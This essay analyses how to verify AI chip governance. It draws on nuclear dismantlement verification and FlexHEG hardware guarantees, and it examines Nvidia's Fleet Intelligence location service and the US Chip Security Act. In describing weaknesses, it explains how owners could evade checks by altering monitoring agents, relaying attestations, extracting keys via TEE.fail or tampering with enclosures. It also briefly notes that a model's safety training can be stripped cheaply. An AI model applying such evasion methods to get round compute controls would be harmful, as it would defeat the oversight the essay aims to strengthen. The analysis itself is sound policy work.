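### The UK–Norway exercises

Britain and Norway tried to give both sides that understanding by designing the equipment together. Britain had offered in 2005 to work with other countries on verifying disarmament, and the two governments began research in 2007. According to Hoibraten (2011), this was the first time a state with nuclear weapons and one without had collaborated on verifying warhead dismantlement. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear states to help others acquire such weapons, so Britain could not show the Norwegians its warhead data.

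For the main exercise, the two countries swapped roles. Norway played "Torland", a nuclear state, and Britain played "Luvania", a non-nuclear state that sent inspectors. The British team made a preparatory visit in December 2008 and returned in June 2009 to monitor the dismantling of a mock weapon. The UK-Norway Initiative (2010) reported that the second visit included the first field test of two jointly designed information barriers. In a follow-up exercise in 2010, Britain played the nuclear state and the organisers paid more attention to how safety and security rules affect inspections, according to slides from JAEA (2016), Japan's atomic energy agency.

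The first prototype detected cobalt-60, a radioactive stand-in for weapon material. A later one measured the ratio of two kinds of plutonium. At first only the two partners knew the design, but the project later published the software and circuit diagrams. It could do so because the secret was the warhead's radiation signature, not the way the machine processed it.

A shared design may still leave people suspicious. The United States and Britain ran their own dismantlement exercise in 2010 and 2011, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that it showed participants' confidence "could be easily disrupted". IPNDV, an international partnership of states with and without nuclear weapons, was more hopeful. Its *Walkthrough Exercise Summary* concluded that information barriers and suitable inspection procedures should allow several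 countries to monitor dismantlement together, though tough challenges remained.

### A processor from the 1970s

Kütt and Glaser tried to make the hardware easier to trust. They built an information barrier around the MOS 6502, a processor from the 1970s that powered early home computers, and ran it on an Apple IIe. Nobody designing the 6502 could have known that it would be used to check warheads, so a backdoor for that purpose is implausible. The chip also has only 4,237 transistors, which leaves little room to hide one. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, reconstructed its complete circuit and built a working copy from separate transistors.

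The prototype counts 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes, and sorts them into 12 energy bands. It then compares the count in each band, *M*ᵢ, with the count in the template, *T*ᵢ:

χ² = Σ (*M*ᵢ − *T*ᵢ)² / *T*ᵢ

A small total means that the object closely resembles the reference warhead, and the two sides would negotiate the maximum allowed total in advance. In tests with laboratory radiation sources, the old computer performed about as well as a modern detector system, but it has not yet had to satisfy a real host and inspector. Not all of its parts are vintage, since two custom circuit boards include a commercial power module and a chip that turns the detector's signals into numbers. Kütt and Glaser published the diagrams and noted that simpler parts could replace the power module. In *Disarmament Hacking 2.0* (2021), Kütt and two colleagues argued for a common open-hardware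 platform that many people could test, instead of a new machine for each project.

The 6502 is far too simple to train a modern AI model, a job done on chips like Nvidia's H100, which has about 19 million times as many transistors. But a licence counter needs far fewer transistors than an H100, so a designer could put one on a separate chip, made with a process old enough that inspectors can photograph the circuits. The designer would still have to stop an owner from disconnecting or ignoring that chip, whereas a host cannot easily disconnect or ignore a detector while an inspector is watching.

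### When the reviewer is also the attacker

Anderson's model can roughly estimate how much chosen reviewers help. Suppose a company's engineers test a secret design for 10,000 hours, reviewers with full access then test it for 20,000 hours, and nobody else tests it. Suppose flaws are also five times harder to find without the design.

| Attacker | Reviewers' findings | Rate at which the attacker's tests succeed |
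|---|---|---|
| Outsider without the design | No reviewers | K/50,000 |
| Outsider without the design | All reported and fixed | K/150,000 |
| Thief with a stolen copy | All reported and fixed | K/30,000 |
| The reviewers' own government | All kept secret | K/10,000 |

Honest reviewers, who report the flaws they find, cut an outsider's success rate by two-thirds, and the company does not have to give smugglers the design. But if the reviewers report nothing, the product keeps its flaws, and the reviewers' government already has any they found. Having the design also lets that government search the product five times as efficiently as it could without it.

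Britain had good reason to report flaws to Huawei because British networks used its equipment. Even so, in 2019 the centre delayed giving Huawei the full details of a nationally significant flaw so that British operators could protect themselves first. A foreign government reviewing an AI chip's licence check would want to expose a hidden kill switch but might not report a way to avoid the licence.

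A supervised reading room would not prevent this. Guards can stop visitors from copying files, but a weakness may be simple enough to remember. Clipper's weakness was a 16-bit checksum, and TEA1's was a step that reduced its key to 32 bits. If the reviewing state is also the most likely attacker, the mechanism must stay secure after that state reads the design, which is Kerckhoffs's requirement. Keeping the design from everyone else then protects mainly against weaker attackers. The company could also withhold the details that would help an intruder most, such as tamper sensor settings, while showing the partner every circuit that can send data or stop the chip. FlexHEG's developers propose widening access in stages.

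Third countries have less evidence. Anyone could read the British board's annual reports, which had no confidential annex in the years when the board gave limited assurance, but nobody outside the arrangement could repeat the review. Britain could not rely on foreign reviews of Huawei either. In 2019 Britain's four operators were using five versions of the software for one 5G base station, and the NCSC had no evidence that other countries used the same versions.

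With a published firmware hash, other countries could at least check whether their chips run the version that the reviewers approved. A third country might also find a joint American and Chinese review more convincing than a review by either one alone, because each would have a reason to expose the other's backdoor. But both might keep quiet about a flaw that let them spy on everyone else.

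## FlexHEG and other proposals for AI chips

FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, is a proposal for a device that rival states could all inspect and rely on. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) starts from much the same problem as nuclear inspection. An inspector who could see everything in a rival's data centre would learn its AI secrets, and no third party is trusted by all the major powers to inspect on their behalf. Instead, a small processor beside each AI chip would do the checking and report only whether the owner had kept to the rules. David Dalrymple, one of the four researchers, had the original idea, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funding body, commissioned the work.

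### Following a training run through the device

FlexHEG puts an AI chip and its memory inside a secure enclosure with a guarantee processor, which watches the chip and checks rules. Suppose an agreement limits how many operations a developer may use to train one model. In the most ambitious version, the check would work like this:

1. Data and instructions reach the AI chip only through an interlock, a component on the data path that the guarantee processor can read and control.
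2. The developer's software declares each operation as the chip performs it. The guarantee processor repeats a random sample to see whether the results match.
3. When the chip sends a result to another chip, the guarantee processor encrypts it and attaches a list of the operations that went into it.
4. The guarantee processor at the other end adds the list to its own.
5. When training ends, the guarantee processors sign a statement that the model took fewer operations than the limit. The inspector learns nothing else about the model.
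6. If the parties have agreed on enforcement as well as checking, the guarantee processor halts the chip before it exceeds the limit.

The lists have to keep a separate count for each chip to avoid counting operations twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. With a single running total, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000, although the two chips performed only 3,000. With separate counts, B's list would attribute 2,000 of its 3,000 operations to A, so A would not add them again. Petrie and Aarne calculate that a list covering a million chips would take up only about 30 megabytes.

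They would like the guarantee processor to match one of the 192 main processing units on Nvidia's Blackwell GPU. If it could therefore recheck one operation in 192, an owner who falsified 600 of them would escape detection with probability

(191/192)⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.04.

The owner can know exactly how this check works, because only the random choice has to be unpredictable.

A simpler check would use a classifier, like the software Ansari describes that detects training from power use and network traffic. Keeping its workings secret would help, but Petrie and Aarne think it would be difficult to hide them from a state, and some agreements would depend on the mechanism being open. They suggest running each new version of the classifier over old logs, since an owner who has read the current version cannot know what later versions will detect.

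### Who can change the rules

The rules are part of the guarantee processor's firmware, so whoever can change the firmware can change the rules. A phone accepts an update signed by its manufacturer, whereas a FlexHEG device would require signatures from at least *k* of *n* named parties, such as governments. The guarantee processor would hash the new firmware, count the parties whose signatures matched the hash and install the firmware only if the count reached *k*.

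Choosing *k* well is hard. With five parties and *k* set at 4, a malicious update would need the signatures of four of them, but any two could block an urgent security fix by refusing to sign. Petrie and Aarne suggest a lower threshold for minor changes, such as adjusting a number within a fixed range.

A buyer who reads the published firmware learns only the current rules. The signing parties could later approve a version that reports each chip's location. Dalrymple wanted permanent limits on future updates to prevent this, but Petrie and colleagues concluded that early versions probably could not have them. Someone would have to define "backdoor" precisely enough for a machine to recognise one, in code that nobody could correct later. Owners could instead have a permanent right to return to a basic set of rules, but then nobody could make them fix a security flaw in that version.

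### Why rivals need to see the design

Each state would have to rule out hidden functions that let an outsider spy on its chips or switch them off, or that let an insider escape the rules that bind everyone else. Petrie and colleagues therefore want the device to be fully open source and auditable. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the proposal, adds that owners could compile each firmware update themselves from the published source.

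The FlexHEG argument for openness differs from Kerckhoffs's, which was about keeping a system secure after the enemy learns its design. The FlexHEG argument is that openness helps persuade a rival to install the device at all, and this would still apply if publication made the device somewhat easier to attack.

The AI chip itself need not be open. An interlock can treat the GPU as a black box and check what goes in and out, so Nvidia could keep its circuits private. Petrie and Aarne favour building the interlock into the network card, which connects a GPU to the rest of the data centre and which another company can make. But only some of the traffic passes through the card. In one of Nvidia's newer racks, 72 GPUs also exchange data over Nvidia's own links, which bypass it. Having the card read the GPUs' memory could provide more information, but a sophisticated owner might be able to fake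 what it reads.

### The part that is hardest to publish

An owner who can open the enclosure and rewire the chip can bypass its governance mechanisms. In the technical report, Petrie and Aarne call for an open design, even though they observe that hardware security commonly relies on obscurity. They write that states "can likely compromise" today's best enclosures, including the level 4 devices. Eight months earlier, they and their colleagues had written that this was unclear. They could not say in either report how much it would cost to break each additional device.

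If states can already defeat enclosures with secret sensors, publishing the sensor details may not help them much, though it could help weaker attackers more. The value of secrecy also depends on the purpose of the attack. Someone avoiding a licence scheme could discover the sensor layout once and use it on thousands of devices, but someone stealing a valuable AI model might need to open only one. Secret sensors would therefore do more to protect models than to enforce licences, though a government might be willing to pay for either.

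One compromise would be to publish the guarantee processor's circuits and firmware but keep the sensor details secret. The chip's owner might accept this, since they mainly need to know that the enclosure cannot send data out and that nobody can trigger its tamper response remotely. They could check much of this from drawings of every wire that crosses the enclosure's wall. Petrie and colleagues also propose separating the tamper response from the guarantee processor to prevent remote triggering. But one type of sensor detects intruders by measuring radio waves inside the enclosure, and an owner who was not allowed to examine it might reasonably fear that a radio signal from outside could destroy the chip.

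The rival government in the agreement would find secret sensors much harder to accept, because it depends on the enclosure to stop the owner from cheating, and the owner's engineers may have helped design that enclosure. If those engineers refused to explain the sensors, the rival would have about as much reason to trust their assurance as ETSI had to trust the one it received about TEA3's odd table.

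Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe an arrangement that could ease this problem, in which each of two rival blocs makes the enclosures for the other's chips. The maker would want its enclosure to resist tampering and would know every sensor in it, but could keep the details from the owner, who is the likely attacker. A deliberate gap would be of little use to the maker without access to the chips. This seems the most promising way to combine secret sensors with trust, although it does not address the owner's fear of remote destruction and offers little to countries outside the two blocs. Aarne and Petrie would not use it for the guarantee processor, because a bloc that planted a flaw in the licence check could restrict its rival's chips.

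Petrie and Aarne lean towards joint design for an enclosure that everyone would use, with engineers justifying each choice to the other side. They think that reviewers can check logic someone else has designed, but that physical defences are a less established science and harder to judge from a finished drawing. However, a participating state could steer the design towards a weakness that only it knows how to exploit, such as vulnerability to a particular laser attack. Petrie and Aarne admit that such flaws may be very hard to protect against.

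### Turning the enclosure into a key

Another option is to keep the secret in each device instead of in the design. A physically unclonable function derives a key from tiny manufacturing differences that nobody can copy. If these differences were in a conductive mesh inside the enclosure wall, every enclosure would have its own key, and cutting the wall would corrupt that key. The drawings could then be public, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires. The enclosure would still need active sensors, because deriving the key may take seconds and some attacks are faster.

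Losing the key also has to stop the chip from working. The designer could encrypt something the chip needs, such as its firmware, so that the chip cannot start without the key. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker could unlock every device by obtaining that firmware once, and that a single rogue employee of the chip's manufacturer could leak it. This approach also conflicts with openness, because the firmware has to stay secret.

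Destroying the chip when the sensors detect an intrusion avoids the need for a secret. Charged capacitors, which engineers could add to existing products, could send a damaging voltage through critical circuits. Alternatively, designers could scatter thousands or millions of tiny one-way switches through the chip, which an alarm would set permanently, disabling the chip. This would be harder to prevent, but the switches have to be part of the chip from the start.

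Cooling makes any of these enclosures harder to build. A single Blackwell GPU gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and the air or liquid coolant has to pass through the enclosure wall or transfer its heat across it. The enclosures also complicate repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, it recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days, many caused by faulty hardware. Technicians would have to replace sealed units whole, or open them under rules that stopped owners from passing off tampering as maintenance.

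### Checking that the processor matches its design

Petrie and Aarne suggest three ways to build confidence that nobody has hidden a backdoor in the guarantee processor. The most direct is to publish the design and compare it with scans of randomly selected chips. Aarne and Petrie give an example in which inspectors test one finished device in 1,000. If a manufacturer had altered 1,000 devices, the inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one. If it had altered a single device to steal a model, they would have a 0.1 per cent chance of picking it.

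Designers could also use a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. Its repetitive structure might make physical changes easier to spot, and anyone could audit the configuration. The manufacturer would not know in advance where the important logic would be. Engineers can arrange the same logic in many equivalent ways, so a backdoor built to attack one arrangement would probably not work on the others.

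The remaining method is to buy guarantee processors from several manufacturers, run the same instructions on all of them and compare the results. If two processors must agree, a single compromised one cannot approve a forbidden operation, but it can stop the chip by disagreeing. With three processors and a majority vote, it takes two compromised processors to do either. Voting does not protect against an error in the shared specification, because all correctly built processors would reproduce it.

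If rival blocs supplied the processors, each could accept the result without trusting the other's chip. A third country could rely on the device as long as it believed the blocs were not colluding. The blocs would have to share the specification, but each might be able to keep its own circuits private, so this method needs less openness than the others. It still needs a comparison circuit that both sides trust, inside an enclosure. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several enclosures, each from a different bloc. They leave the details of the comparison open, and some would be awkward, since two honest processors would generate different random numbers, and therefore different keys, unless they had a safe way to agree on the numbers.

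### Opening the documents later

Petrie and colleagues aim for a fully open device but do not expect the first ones to be open. Their hypothetical path starts with commercial products that protect AI models from theft, using security features that GPUs already have, a custom network card, and ordinary locks, seals and cameras. Governments might then require these products in some data centres. Once major states wanted an agreement, they would share the design documents and source code, and experts from the other side would question each decision. These experts would also take samples apart to check them against the documents. Flaws would go on a list for the next generation, which the states would approve together.

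Export controls were supposed to create some of the early demand. US rules issued in January 2025 would have required extra security at certain foreign data centres, but in May the government announced that it was rescinding them.

The staged path is more realistic than expecting chipmakers to publish everything now. But the rival's experts would first see the design when the chips were already in use, some perhaps in the rival's own country, and the circuits could no longer be corrected. Commercial deadlines make flaws more likely. Aarne and Petrie note that chip developers rush products out and that buyers are poorly equipped to judge their security. Petrie and colleagues hope that inspections, whistleblowers and espionage would make flaws hard to exploit in the meantime. Chipmakers could instead publish the guarantee processor's design early and delay sharing only the rest. The open roots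 of trust Caliptra and OpenTitan already follow this approach in part.

### A separate chip, embedded blocks or firmware

The three main proposals for controlling AI chips divide differently into open and closed parts.

| Proposal | Where the check runs | What outsiders could read | What would probably stay closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexHEG with a separate processor | Beside the AI chip | The processor's circuits, firmware and rules | The AI chip |
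| Embedded off-switch | In thousands of blocks throughout the AI chip | The design of a block | The circuits around the blocks |
| Offline licensing | On controllers the AI chip already has | The licence format and the counting rule | The firmware and the controllers |

In 2024, Petrie and colleagues preferred to put the guarantee processor on a separate chip because outsiders could audit it more easily there than inside a closed GPU. They also listed the opposite approach of obfuscating the processor by mixing it with the GPU's other circuits. A separate processor is easier to remove, and smugglers could intercept GPUs before anyone fitted one. Manufacturers could counter both risks by cryptographically pairing each GPU with its processor, so that the GPU would not run without it.

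*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes security blocks that are as difficult as possible to remove. An attacker would have to disable them one by one without damaging the logic beside them. If each edit had a one in 1,000 chance of ruining the chip, an attacker who had to make 10,000 edits would succeed on about one chip in 22,000. With a one in 10,000 chance, the attacker would succeed on 37 per cent of chips. Publishing the positions of the blocks would save the attacker some mapping, but the attacker would still have to make every edit.

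The main type of block can be public because it contains only a public key. Other types would protect against a flaw in the first. Some would use secret keys, in case a quantum computer broke the public-key method. Others would use no cryptography and would instead store 10,000 random bits. Each monthly licence would have to quote 50 of these bits, which the block would choose at random. After five years and 100 licences, an eavesdropper might know half the bits and would have to guess the other 25 in a typical request. At one guess a second, trying all 2²⁵ combinations would take about a year.

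Whoever issued those licences would need a copy of every secret. If 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips worked this way, the copies would fill only about 1.25 terabytes, which a thief could carry out on one drive. Clipper's database of escrowed keys had the same weakness.

To be sure that an owner could not route work around the blocks, outside auditors would also need the physical layout of the whole AI chip, which is its manufacturer's most valuable secret. Petrie acknowledges that outsiders' trust would depend on a detailed investigation of the design, manufacturing and key loading. Petrie and Aarne propose keeping an integrated guarantee processor in its own area of the chip so that the manufacturer could publish that part alone. This would help auditors, but it would also give attackers a single place to target.

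The off-switch could leak data too. At each renewal the chip must send about 10 kilobytes of random numbers, and encrypted secrets would look the same. An owner could insist on another variant Petrie describes, in which each request consists of the block's serial number and a counter. The owner could predict those values and would notice if the chip sent anything else.

Offline licensing, the firmware scheme that Petrie proposed in 2024, avoids this worry because its numbered licences do not require the chip to send anything. An owner could deliver licences over a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction. The scheme would also be the quickest to introduce, since it needs no new hardware. But only the manufacturer can sign the firmware, and it runs on controllers whose circuits are secret. Nvidia's GPUs reportedly contain 10 to 40 such controllers based on RISC-V,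 a public instruction set that does not show how Nvidia built them.

Nvidia appears to have formally verified some of its security code, which means proving mathematically that the code meets a specification. Formal verification could make a firmware licence check much harder to break. The proof would reassure a foreign buyer only if Nvidia also let the buyer check it against the code and specification. Petrie and colleagues recommend encouraging companies to release such modules as open source, and name Nvidia's GPU System Processor as an example.

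### Prototypes, schedules and objections

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a short memo from August 2024, set a goal of compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. A team was then building an open-source proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor. Petrie and colleagues described it as a starting point that would not meet all the security requirements. The prototype that Petrie and Aarne mentioned in April 2025 measures a chip's power use in fine detail, which is far short of an interlock inside a tamper-proof enclosure.

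On the software side, the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were using the trusted execution environments in existing processors to create signed records of how a developer trained a model. Such records can show what software ran on a chip, but they do not stop the owner from running something else.

Petrie and Aarne estimated that an outside team could develop a working FlexHEG system for $10 million to $100 million. They allotted 10 to 40 person-years to designing the guarantee processor and only 2 to 10 to the enclosure, although they expected states to be able to defeat the enclosure. They planned only for tamper evidence at first, partly because they expected companies to develop stronger enclosures to protect their own models. Commercial suppliers with good reasons for secrecy may therefore end up developing the least open part of the system.

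FlexHEG's proponents wanted it ready for large data centres by 2027. They estimated that new AI chips with FlexHEG built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in advanced AI development. By that estimate, even if work had started in April 2025, the new chips would displace older ones in late 2028 at the earliest. Devices added to existing chips might be ready in two to four years if they proved easy to fit.

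The developers have also given up some of their original claims. The 2024 memo said that FlexHEG would remove the need for chip registries, location tracking and even human inspections. By April 2025, Petrie and colleagues thought that occasional inspections were probably necessary, because complete trust in a technology is not justified until it has been widely used. Inspectors would need to know where the chips were, which would require a registry. Petrie and colleagues also accept that a worldwide system for controlling AI chips could be abused, and propose reducing this risk by requiring several major states to approve each rule.

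Gomes (2026) broadly supports FlexHEG in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. He wants developers to be able to share AI models widely while the chips that run them check for compliance, but lists older hardware, large-scale attestation and civil liberties among the unsolved problems. Some of his evidence also shows that the chips' checks would miss a lot. Researchers have removed a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. Someone could do similar work on a downloaded model with an ordinary graphics card, and Petrie and colleagues claim only that FlexHEG could govern the most computationally demanding AI development.

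## Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence and the dispute over backdoors

FlexHEG is still at the prototype stage, but Nvidia already offers Fleet Intelligence, a service that reports on the GPUs in its customers' data centres, including their approximate locations. It began as an optional maintenance tool, but in November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud companies to use it. By then, US lawmakers had spent 18 months pressing for location checks on exported chips, and China's internet regulator had questioned whether Nvidia's chips already contained them. Nvidia has published the source code of the program that customers install, but not the method its servers use to estimate a location.

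### Lawmakers, a regulator and Nvidia's denial

Members of both parties introduced the *Chip Security Act* in the US Congress in May 2025. The bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that year that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* contrasts this with a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer that a single smuggled shipment could contain 10,000 GPUs.

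In July the White House said the government should explore location verification. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), to which Nvidia belongs, and the trade group TechNet urged the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider the bill's "burdensome" requirements. They wanted a review of technical feasibility and standards before any legislation.

China reacted to the proposal before it became law. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a less powerful AI chip designed for the Chinese market. In a statement quoted in TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), the regulator cited the American lawmakers' plans and claimed that US experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown. It told Nvidia to explain the risks and supply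 documents.

The claim about tracking had some basis. James Petrie told Transformer that, according to Nvidia's documentation, the company's processors already contain the key needed for a location check. The same key supports ordinary attestation, so a buyer who found it could not tell whether anyone planned to use it for tracking.

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, responded in August with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, in which he denied that Nvidia's GPUs contained any of the three. He argued that hackers would eventually find any built-in control, and compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. He did not object to optional monitoring software that was open and worked with the user's knowledge and consent.

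This is a good argument against kill switches, but the bill did not require one. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, quotes a clause stating that the bill does not require mechanisms that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The group says this clause forbids kill switches, but as quoted, it only means that the bill does not require them.

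Both Reber and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, which opposes the bill, cited the Clipper chip as a warning. Blaze's attack on Clipper let users shut the government out. It did not let anyone listen in, so the center is wrong to say that Clipper's flaw allowed unauthorised access through the backdoor. Clipper's database of escrowed keys is a better warning, but a location check does not need such a database because the verifier holds only public keys.

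The center also doubted that location checks would work reliably at scale. Reber's denial did not resolve that doubt, and it gave the Chinese regulator no way to confirm what was in the H20. He had called for "independent validation" of security products, but his denial offered only the company's word about a closed chip.

### From an optional tool to a requirement

In December 2025 Nvidia announced an "opt-in, customer-installed" service for monitoring GPUs. The announcement covered power use, overheating and faulty parts, but not smuggling. Nvidia promised to publish the source code of the program that would run on customers' servers. It also repeated that its GPUs had no "hardware tracking technology".

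According to TRT World, an Nvidia official said the same service could also estimate a chip's location from delays in its communication with servers run by Nvidia. This does not strictly contradict the announcement, because the chip only has to sign a reply while software elsewhere does the timing. But a foreign buyer worried about tracking would care little whether hardware or software did it.

Nvidia had published the program's code by March 2026 and released the full service free of charge that May. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the service. Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out computing power for AI. The service would let them prove the identity and location of their chips in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency. Nvidia said the service already covered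 more than 100,000 GPUs, equal to about ten of the largest shipments Grunewald described.

Three days later Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

The new rule made Reber's distinction between optional software and imposed controls less clear. A neocloud still knows about the program and installs it, but it may lose its supply of chips if it refuses. It therefore has more reason to want to read the code than a customer who can decline without that risk.

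### How a GPU reports to Nvidia

The program that customers install is called the agent. Nvidia's technical introduction and its *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* describe a process that works roughly like this:

1. The owner installs the agent on a server and enrols it with a token, a temporary password that Nvidia's website issues.
2. The agent reads the GPU's temperature, power use, workload and errors, along with details of the server, its network and its software. It streams these readings, known as telemetry, to Nvidia's cloud service.
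3. The agent also obtains measurements from the GPU that show whether its firmware and settings are as they should be. The GPU signs them with a key whose certificate leads back to Nvidia's root of trust.
4. A separate Nvidia service checks the signature and compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia recorded when it built the firmware.
5. The result, pass or fail, appears on the owner's dashboard. The check runs daily or whenever the owner requests it.

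Steps 3 to 5 work only on Blackwell GPUs and the newer Vera Rubin generation. The service can monitor older Hopper chips, including the H100, H200 and H20, but does not offer attestation for them, so Nvidia has to rely on the agent's unverified reports.

None of the five steps establishes where the GPU is. The user guide describes a location field, the "compute zone", but the customer fills it in. A newly enrolled machine appears as "Unassigned" until someone puts it in a zone, such as a data centre or a country. A smuggler could presumably choose "Malaysia" for a machine that is somewhere else. Nvidia's servers may check the label against measured delays, as the official's account suggests, but the guide does not explain how. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that the November announcement did not specify a method either.

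### What an owner can learn from the agent's code

The agent's code page (2026) shows that Nvidia released the agent under the Apache licence, which lets anyone read, change and redistribute the code. Owners can build the agent from source and have it write its readings to a local file instead of sending them. They can therefore check Nvidia's claims that the agent changes nothing on the server and collects only data about the machine. For example, a bank that rents GPUs could confirm that the agent does not copy customer records.

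| Part of the service | What an owner can check | What the owner has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | What it reads and what it sends | Very little |
| GPU firmware | Whether Nvidia's service approves the version | What that version does |
| Signing keys | Whether a certificate comes from Nvidia | Who else could issue one |
| Nvidia's cloud service | The results on the dashboard | What Nvidia infers from the data and who sees it |
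| Location | The zone the owner entered | How Nvidia's servers estimate the real one |

The last two rows matter because any server that receives a message also gets the sender's internet address and the time of arrival, whatever the message contains. An owner could read every line of the agent's code, find no location in the telemetry, and still not know how precisely Nvidia could locate the machine.

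The agent's code also can't show whether something else on the server is sending data. Owners can reduce this risk by blocking all outgoing traffic except the agent's. But a hidden shutdown command might never send anything, so neither the agent's code nor the firewall would reveal it.

### What the code gives an evader

The owner controls the server and can change the agent to report false temperatures or a false workload. The published source code makes this easier because it shows the data format, but keeping the code closed would not have added much protection. If an engineer earning $200,000 a year needed a month to work out the format by studying the running program, the work would cost about $17,000, or about $7 for each of the 2,400 chips in the CNAS example.

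Anything the agent reports without the GPU's signature is therefore only the owner's claim. An altered agent can withhold signed measurements, but it can't change them undetected without the chip's private key, and reading the agent's source code does not reveal that key.

A valid signature still proves only which chip replied. A server in Singapore could forward Nvidia's request to a GPU in Shenzhen and pass back a genuine answer. Only the delay would give this away. The two cities are about 2,600 km apart, so the detour adds at least

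2 × 2,600 / 200 = 26 milliseconds

to the round trip by fibre. A verifier that allowed for honest chips sometimes replying 30 milliseconds late would let the chip in Shenzhen pass. The accuracy of the check therefore depends on how consistently the GPU responds, and Nvidia could publish test results on this without helping anyone cheat.

An evader can also switch the agent off. A missing report might mean that the owner has smuggled the GPU, but the chip could also have broken down or lost its connection, so someone has to notice that the report is missing and investigate. Nvidia says it will keep visiting customers' sites, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reported that the company had not disclosed how it would enforce the requirement or penalise customers who ignored it.

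A cloud company that wants more chips has a reason to keep reporting, but a shell company that already has all the chips it wants does not. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) quotes an executive at a hardware supplier with a base in Malaysia, who said his company would adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval for GPUs.

### TEE.fail and forged attestations

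Nvidia could try to stop owners from altering the agent by running it in a trusted execution environment on the server's main processor, which would attest that the agent was genuine. The TEE.fail attack, which exposed attestation keys from Intel and AMD processors with less than $1,000 of equipment, suggests that a determined owner could defeat this protection.

CyberInsider credits the attack to researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix. It worked because Intel and AMD used deterministic memory encryption, in which the same data in the same place always encrypts to the same result. The researchers used these patterns to recover the keys, in some cases from fully updated machines. Similar attacks announced a few weeks earlier had worked only on an older type of memory.

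Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that the attacker needs physical access and control of the server's operating system. The owner of a GPU server has both.

SecurityWeek reported that the stolen keys also undermined attestation for Nvidia's GPUs. The researchers said attackers could run AI work "without any TEE protections" while a remote customer still believed the hardware was protecting its data (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025).

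But the researchers did not take a key from a GPU, so their work does not show that an owner can forge the GPU's own signature in Fleet Intelligence. The attack would defeat a location check that relied on the main processor to verify the agent, but it might not defeat one that relied only on a key inside the GPU.

Intel (2025) repeated that such physical attacks were out of scope, and SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned a fix.

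### What the Chip Security Act would require

The bill became more flexible as it moved through Congress. The May 2025 version required chips to be "outfitted" with security mechanisms. A draft substitute posted by the House Rules Committee allowed regular on-site audits and certification by American companies that kept control of their chips as alternatives. The text of 29 August 2025 extended the deadline to a year and required only a mechanism that "permits location verification", using feasible and appropriate technology.

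FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025) records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. John Moolenaar, a Republican sponsor who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said it would keep China from getting around export controls. That same month, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) called the mechanisms the bill requires "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", as quoted in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026).

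Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the bill, gave a different account of Nvidia's position. According to Infobae, he told MIT Technology Review that company representatives had said privately that they could do what the bill asked. He added that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm it. Nvidia's decision in November to require Fleet Intelligence makes his account more believable, but it does not prove that the tool can reliably detect a smuggled chip.

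By November the Senate had put the Chip Security Act into its version of the annual defence act. The Trump administration had discussed the bill with lawmakers without endorsing it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the final package. The bill was therefore likely to become law, though Congress still had to pass the package.

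The location requirement in the 2025 texts sets a goal and leaves the method open. A company that complied through site visits might have no technical design to publish. The requirement does not oblige a manufacturer to publish its mechanism, submit it to independent testers or keep it confidential. Negotiators had not released the final wording when Eastland wrote, but she reported that the changes were minimal and described the mechanism as either location tracking or inventory monitoring. Unless the final text adds a duty to publish or test, the Commerce Department will probably have to decide in its rules whether to require either.

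The next bill, which Foster plans to propose, would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate. Each chip would have to verify its licence before it could connect. This could sharpen the dispute over backdoors. While the Chip Security Act would only show where a chip was, a licence could stop it from working, which is much closer to what Reber meant by a kill switch.

### Chinese views after Nvidia opened the agent

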